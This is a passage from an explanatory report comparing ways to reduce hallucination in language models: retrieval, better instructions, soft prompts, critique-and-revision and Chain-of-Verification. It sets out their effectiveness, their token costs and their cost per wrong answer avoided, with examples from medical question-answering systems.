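A strong model may not need retrieved documents for common facts. Fan and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of about 1% hallucinations for the GPT-5 family on long answers about well-documented topics, without browsing. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues cite research in which smaller models benefited from retrieval, while larger ones such as GPT-4 often gained little or did worse on common questions. Prompting the model to reason first or revise its answer is more promising here, because the remaining errors are more likely to be failures of recall. A search is still useful when the user needs a source to check.

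Retrieval helps most with rare facts. It produced the large gain on PopQA, and PerplexityAI had higher precision than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts, although it scored lower overall. Instructions to abstain are less reliable for such questions than they may appear. In a separate test without search, Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about nonexistent artworks and papers but tended to guess about real, obscure ones. They suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure subject to produce a plausible answer.

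Prompting or revision from memory cannot recover a fact that is newer than the model's training data. A prompt can at best make the model say that its information may be out of date. The same applies when the model has learned both an old and a new version of a fact and mixes them up. In the earlier endocarditis study, GPT-4o still cited advice from the 2007 guideline, which the 2021 version had replaced. With the new guideline available for retrieval, all ten models identified it as the current one, though they still answered some questions about its contents incorrectly.

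When the user already has the right document, searching for more may only add distractions. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a study of industrial uses, argues that a search index is impractical in narrow technical fields because the same words and acronyms have several meanings. It proposes assembling the relevant context for each request and putting it in the prompt instead. Any remaining errors come mostly from misreading the text or adding to it, as in the experiments where models invented details despite being given the source. Better instructions and soft prompts can help more in this case because the model already has the facts it needs.

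## What each method costs to run and maintain

For the same model and question, the most expensive of these methods can cost about nine times as much as the cheapest. A better instruction needs one model call per question, the same as no instruction. One round of critique and revision needs three calls (draft, critique and rewrite), and two rounds need five.

Chain-of-Verification, which checks a draft by answering separate questions about it, needs n + 3 model calls for n questions: one for the draft, one to plan the questions, n to answer them and one for the rewrite. The version that also compares each answer with the draft needs 2n + 3. With ten questions, the two versions need 13 and 23 calls.

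Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that the calls that answer the questions can run in parallel, which saves time but not money. If every call takes two seconds, 13 calls take 26 seconds one after another but only 8 seconds when the answering calls run in parallel, because the process then has four sequential steps. Critique and revision can't run in parallel because each call uses the text from the one before, so two rounds take 10 seconds, longer than the 13 calls with parallel answering.

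### The price of 1,000 questions

The number of calls is a poor guide to price, because providers charge by the token and charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to 1,000 questions under the following assumptions:

- A question takes 100 tokens, and so does each added instruction. A draft, critique or rewrite takes 200 tokens, or about 150 words.
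- In the second round of revision, the rewriting prompt also contains the first draft and its critique.
- Chain-of-Verification asks ten questions of 20 tokens each and gets answers of 30 tokens. Each of those calls has 50 input tokens, and each comparison with the draft has 300 input tokens and 20 output tokens.
- Retrieval adds five passages of 400 tokens each from the user's own document store.
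- The model does not reason before it replies.

| | Calls | Input tokens per question | Output tokens per question | Cost of 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 1 | 100 | 200 | $8.80 |
| Better instruction | 1 | 200 | 200 | $9.60 |
| Soft prompt of 40 vectors | 1 | 140 | 200 | $9.12 |
| Retrieval | 1 | 2,200 | 200 | $25.60 |
| One round of revision | 3 | 1,100 | 600 | $32.80 |
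| Chain-of-Verification | 13 | 1,900 | 900 | $51.20 |
| Two rounds of revision | 5 | 2,500 | 1,000 | $60.00 |
| Chain-of-Verification with comparison | 23 | 5,100 | 1,100 | $84.80 |

The soft-prompt figure is hypothetical, because Fable's weights are not public and customers can't insert vectors into its input. The retrieval figure excludes the cost of searching. A web search service that charged one cent per query would add $10 per 1,000 queries.

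Chain-of-Verification makes 13 calls but costs less than two rounds of revision, which make five, because most of its calls are very short. Answering all ten verification questions in one prompt would cut the calls from 13 to four but save only $2. Generating three independent answers, as in self-consistency, would cost $26.40, which is less than one round of revision because no call takes an earlier draft as input.

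Worked examples can raise these costs substantially. Dhuliawala and colleagues put examples in every prompt. If each of the 13 prompts contained 1,000 tokens of examples, the bill would rise from $51 to $155. With caching, the provider stores the repeated text and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it, which cuts the extra cost from $104 to under $3, plus a storage charge.

With reasoning, the number of calls again has a large effect on cost. Providers usually bill reasoning as output, so 1,000 tokens of it add four cents to each call. If the model reasoned that much on every call, answering 1,000 questions would cost $49 with a single call per question, $153 with one round of revision, and $571 or $1,005 with Chain-of-Verification, depending on whether it used 13 or 23 calls per question. A single answer with reasoning costs less than two rounds of revision without it.

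Developers who can wait for results may pay less by using batch processing, in which the provider handles many requests together and returns the results later. In an older Anthropic price list, the batch rate is half the standard rate. Batch processing suits a better instruction or a soft prompt, which needs only one batch, more than a round of revision, which needs three batches run one after another.

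### Testing instructions and training soft prompts

Writing an instruction costs almost nothing, but testing it can be expensive. Trying 20 wordings on 200 questions takes 4,000 calls, or about $38 at the prices above. Paying a person $40 an hour to grade the answers, at three minutes each, would add $8,000. Having a model grade them against an answer key avoids most of that expense, though someone still has to check a sample of the grades. The developer also has to repeat the test when the model changes, because the same instruction can have different effects on different models.

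Soft prompts take little storage and add little computation when the model runs. Siddiqui and colleagues trained about 1.16 million parameters for Gemma, compared with 148 million for QLoRA, a common method of light fine-tuning. This 128-fold difference in parameters brings a much smaller saving in computing, because every training step still involves the whole model. After training, the soft prompt takes up 40 input positions, about as many as one or two sentences.

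The training data can cost far more than the computing. Siddiqui and colleagues took theirs from public collections, including 8,600 questions with both a correct and a plausible false answer. A company with specialised questions may have to write its own examples, and writing 8,600 at three minutes each and $40 an hour would cost $17,200. A made-up task like SynTra's lists of names avoids this expense but may transfer less well to the real task.

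The developer must also choose the settings. Siddiqui and colleagues tried several lengths and sizes of soft prompt, and chose different settings for Gemma and Llama. A soft prompt works only with the model it was made for, so the developer must train another one for each new model, but can reuse the examples. Soft prompts also let one copy of the model serve several purposes, for instance by using a more cautious soft prompt for sensitive questions.

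### Building a document store

Retrieval needs no training, but someone has to prepare the documents. *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines. A program splits the guidelines into short pieces, converts each piece into a vector that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors in a database. When a doctor asks a question, the program converts the question into a vector too and looks for the pieces with the closest vectors.

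Kabak and colleagues contrast this with their earlier practice of turning guidelines into hand-written rules, which often took three to six months of analysis and another three to six of programming and testing. With retrieval, they can add a new medical field by adding its guidelines. Unlike a soft prompt, the store also keeps working when the model that writes the answers changes. But the store must be kept up to date, because an outdated guideline can make the model confidently wrong.

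Kabak and colleagues also list lower computing costs as an advantage of retrieval, while Siddiqui and colleagues list the delay it adds as a drawback. Both can be right, because retrieval makes any given model more expensive to run but may allow a developer to use a cheaper one. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison. At those prices, 1,000 questions with retrieved passages would cost $4.80 before search fees, compared with $8.80 for Fable without any passages. The developer would have to test whether Hydrogen answers as well as Fable.

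### Compulsory web checking

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) reports that requiring a web check for every answer cut hallucination from about 10% to about 3%, but made answers take three to five times as long. The figures come from Boulanger's earlier paper on MedROAD V2, a medical records system with an assistant based on Claude.

These figures are rough. Two doctors assessed 50 cases for the earlier paper, and 50 is too few to measure a rate of 3% with any precision. Boulanger also describes its figures for the system's speed as estimates, and the delay from web checking may be an estimate too.

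The overall average of 3% also hides large differences between types of error. Web checking reduced fabricated citations by 85–95% but errors in drug doses by only 50–60%. Boulanger puts the rate of dosing errors without checking at 15–25%, so checking would leave a rate of about 6–12.5%, which matters more than the average to a doctor asking about a dose.

The next version, MedROAD V3, has no web search. Its model only summarises a patient's risk score and the measurements behind it. An ordinary program then checks whether the numbers in the summary match the data in the prompt. If fewer than 90% match, the system discards the summary and uses a fixed template.

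This check needs no extra model call, which makes it attractive for grounded tasks, but it can't catch a bad recommendation that contains no numbers. Boulanger found the system's automatic checks "inert" in a test on 180 summaries, so their benefit is unproven. Boulanger also warns against assuming that V3 has the 3% rate, because V3 lacks the search that produced that rate.

### The cost per wrong answer avoided

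Prices alone don't show which method is the best value. Suppose that the model answers 600 of the 1,000 questions correctly and 400 wrongly when it gets no help. The effects below are assumptions based on earlier results, and none of them is a measurement of Fable:

- An instruction that allows "I don't know" withholds half of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, close to what Zong and colleagues found for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.
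- The soft prompt removes 30 wrong answers, of which 22 become abstentions and 8 become right. This is about what Siddiqui and colleagues' method achieved per 1,000 questions with Gemma, leaving out SimpleQA.
- One round of revision turns a net 60 wrong answers into right ones, in line with Gemma's results on TriviaQA. This is generous, since several other experiments found no gain.
- Retrieval raises accuracy to 80%, as in the earlier example in which the search found the answer for 77% of questions.

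The last column adds the cost of having a person answer each question that the model declines, at three minutes and $2 per question.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Extra model cost | Model cost per wrong answer avoided | Including people's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" instruction | 510 | 200 | 290 | $0.80 | 0.4 cents | $2.90 |
| Soft prompt | 608 | 370 | 22 | $0.32 | 1 cent | $1.48 |
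| One round of revision | 660 | 340 | 0 | $24.00 | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Retrieval | 800 | 200 | 0 | $16.80 | 8 cents | 8 cents |

The instruction is by far the cheapest method before counting the 290 questions it leaves unanswered. If people answer all of those correctly, the result is 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, the same as with retrieval, but it costs $564 more. If nobody answers them, users lose 90 right answers, or 0.45 for each wrong answer avoided. If a right answer is worth $1 to the user, that loss raises the cost of avoiding an error from 0.4 cents to about 45 cents.

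Retrieval's price excludes the upkeep of the document store. If upkeep took 50 hours a month at $40 an hour, it would cost $2,000. Retrieval would then be cheaper than the instruction to abstain plus human answers only above about 3,500 questions a month. A small office with a few hundred questions a month would spend less by having people answer the ones the model declines.

The soft prompt has a similar fixed cost. If a company had to spend $17,200 writing its own 8,600 examples, it would have to use the soft prompt on about 1.4 million questions before the cost of the examples fell to 40 cents per wrong answer avoided.

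The table leaves out Chain-of-Verification because its best results are measured in single facts within a text, not whole answers. To match revision's cost of 40 cents per wrong answer avoided, it would have to avoid 106 wrong answers per 1,000 questions if it made 13 calls per question, or 190 if it made 23.

A developer could combine two of the methods and search only when the model says "I don't know". This would cost about $17 per 1,000 questions instead of $25.60. If retrieval answered 80% of the 290 declined questions correctly, the combined method would give 742 right answers and 258 wrong ones. Compared with searching every time, it would save about $9 but give 58 more wrong answers, which is worthwhile only if each error costs the developer less than about 15 cents.

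In medicine or law, a person may have to check every answer. At $2 per answer, checking costs $2,000 per 1,000 questions, and the most expensive method in the price table adds less than 4% to that. Shortening each check by ten seconds would save about $111, more than any method in the table costs to run. Links to retrieved sources could shorten the checks. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that users could also read the verification questions and answers, but these come from the same model's memory, so they are not independent evidence.

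### When prices change

Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, while Google scheduled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon to double on December 1, 2026, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Both companies charge five times as much for output as for input on these models, so if token counts stay the same, a price change or a switch between the models changes the cost of every method by the same proportion.

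Changes in model prices do affect the comparison with human work. If Fable's prices fell to a tenth of their current level, one round of revision would cost 4 cents per wrong answer avoided instead of 40, and cost would hardly be a reason to reject it. The "I don't know" instruction would still cost about $2.90 when people answer the questions the model declines, because almost all of that is wages. Retrieval would still need about 3,500 questions a month to cover the upkeep of its documents.

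Differences in price between models can also make revision a poor use of money. Drafting, criticising and rewriting 1,000 answers with Gemini 4 Carbon costs $16.40 at the new price, while answering each of the 1,000 questions once with Fable costs $8.80 in total. A developer considering revision with a cheaper model should therefore also test a single answer from a more expensive one.
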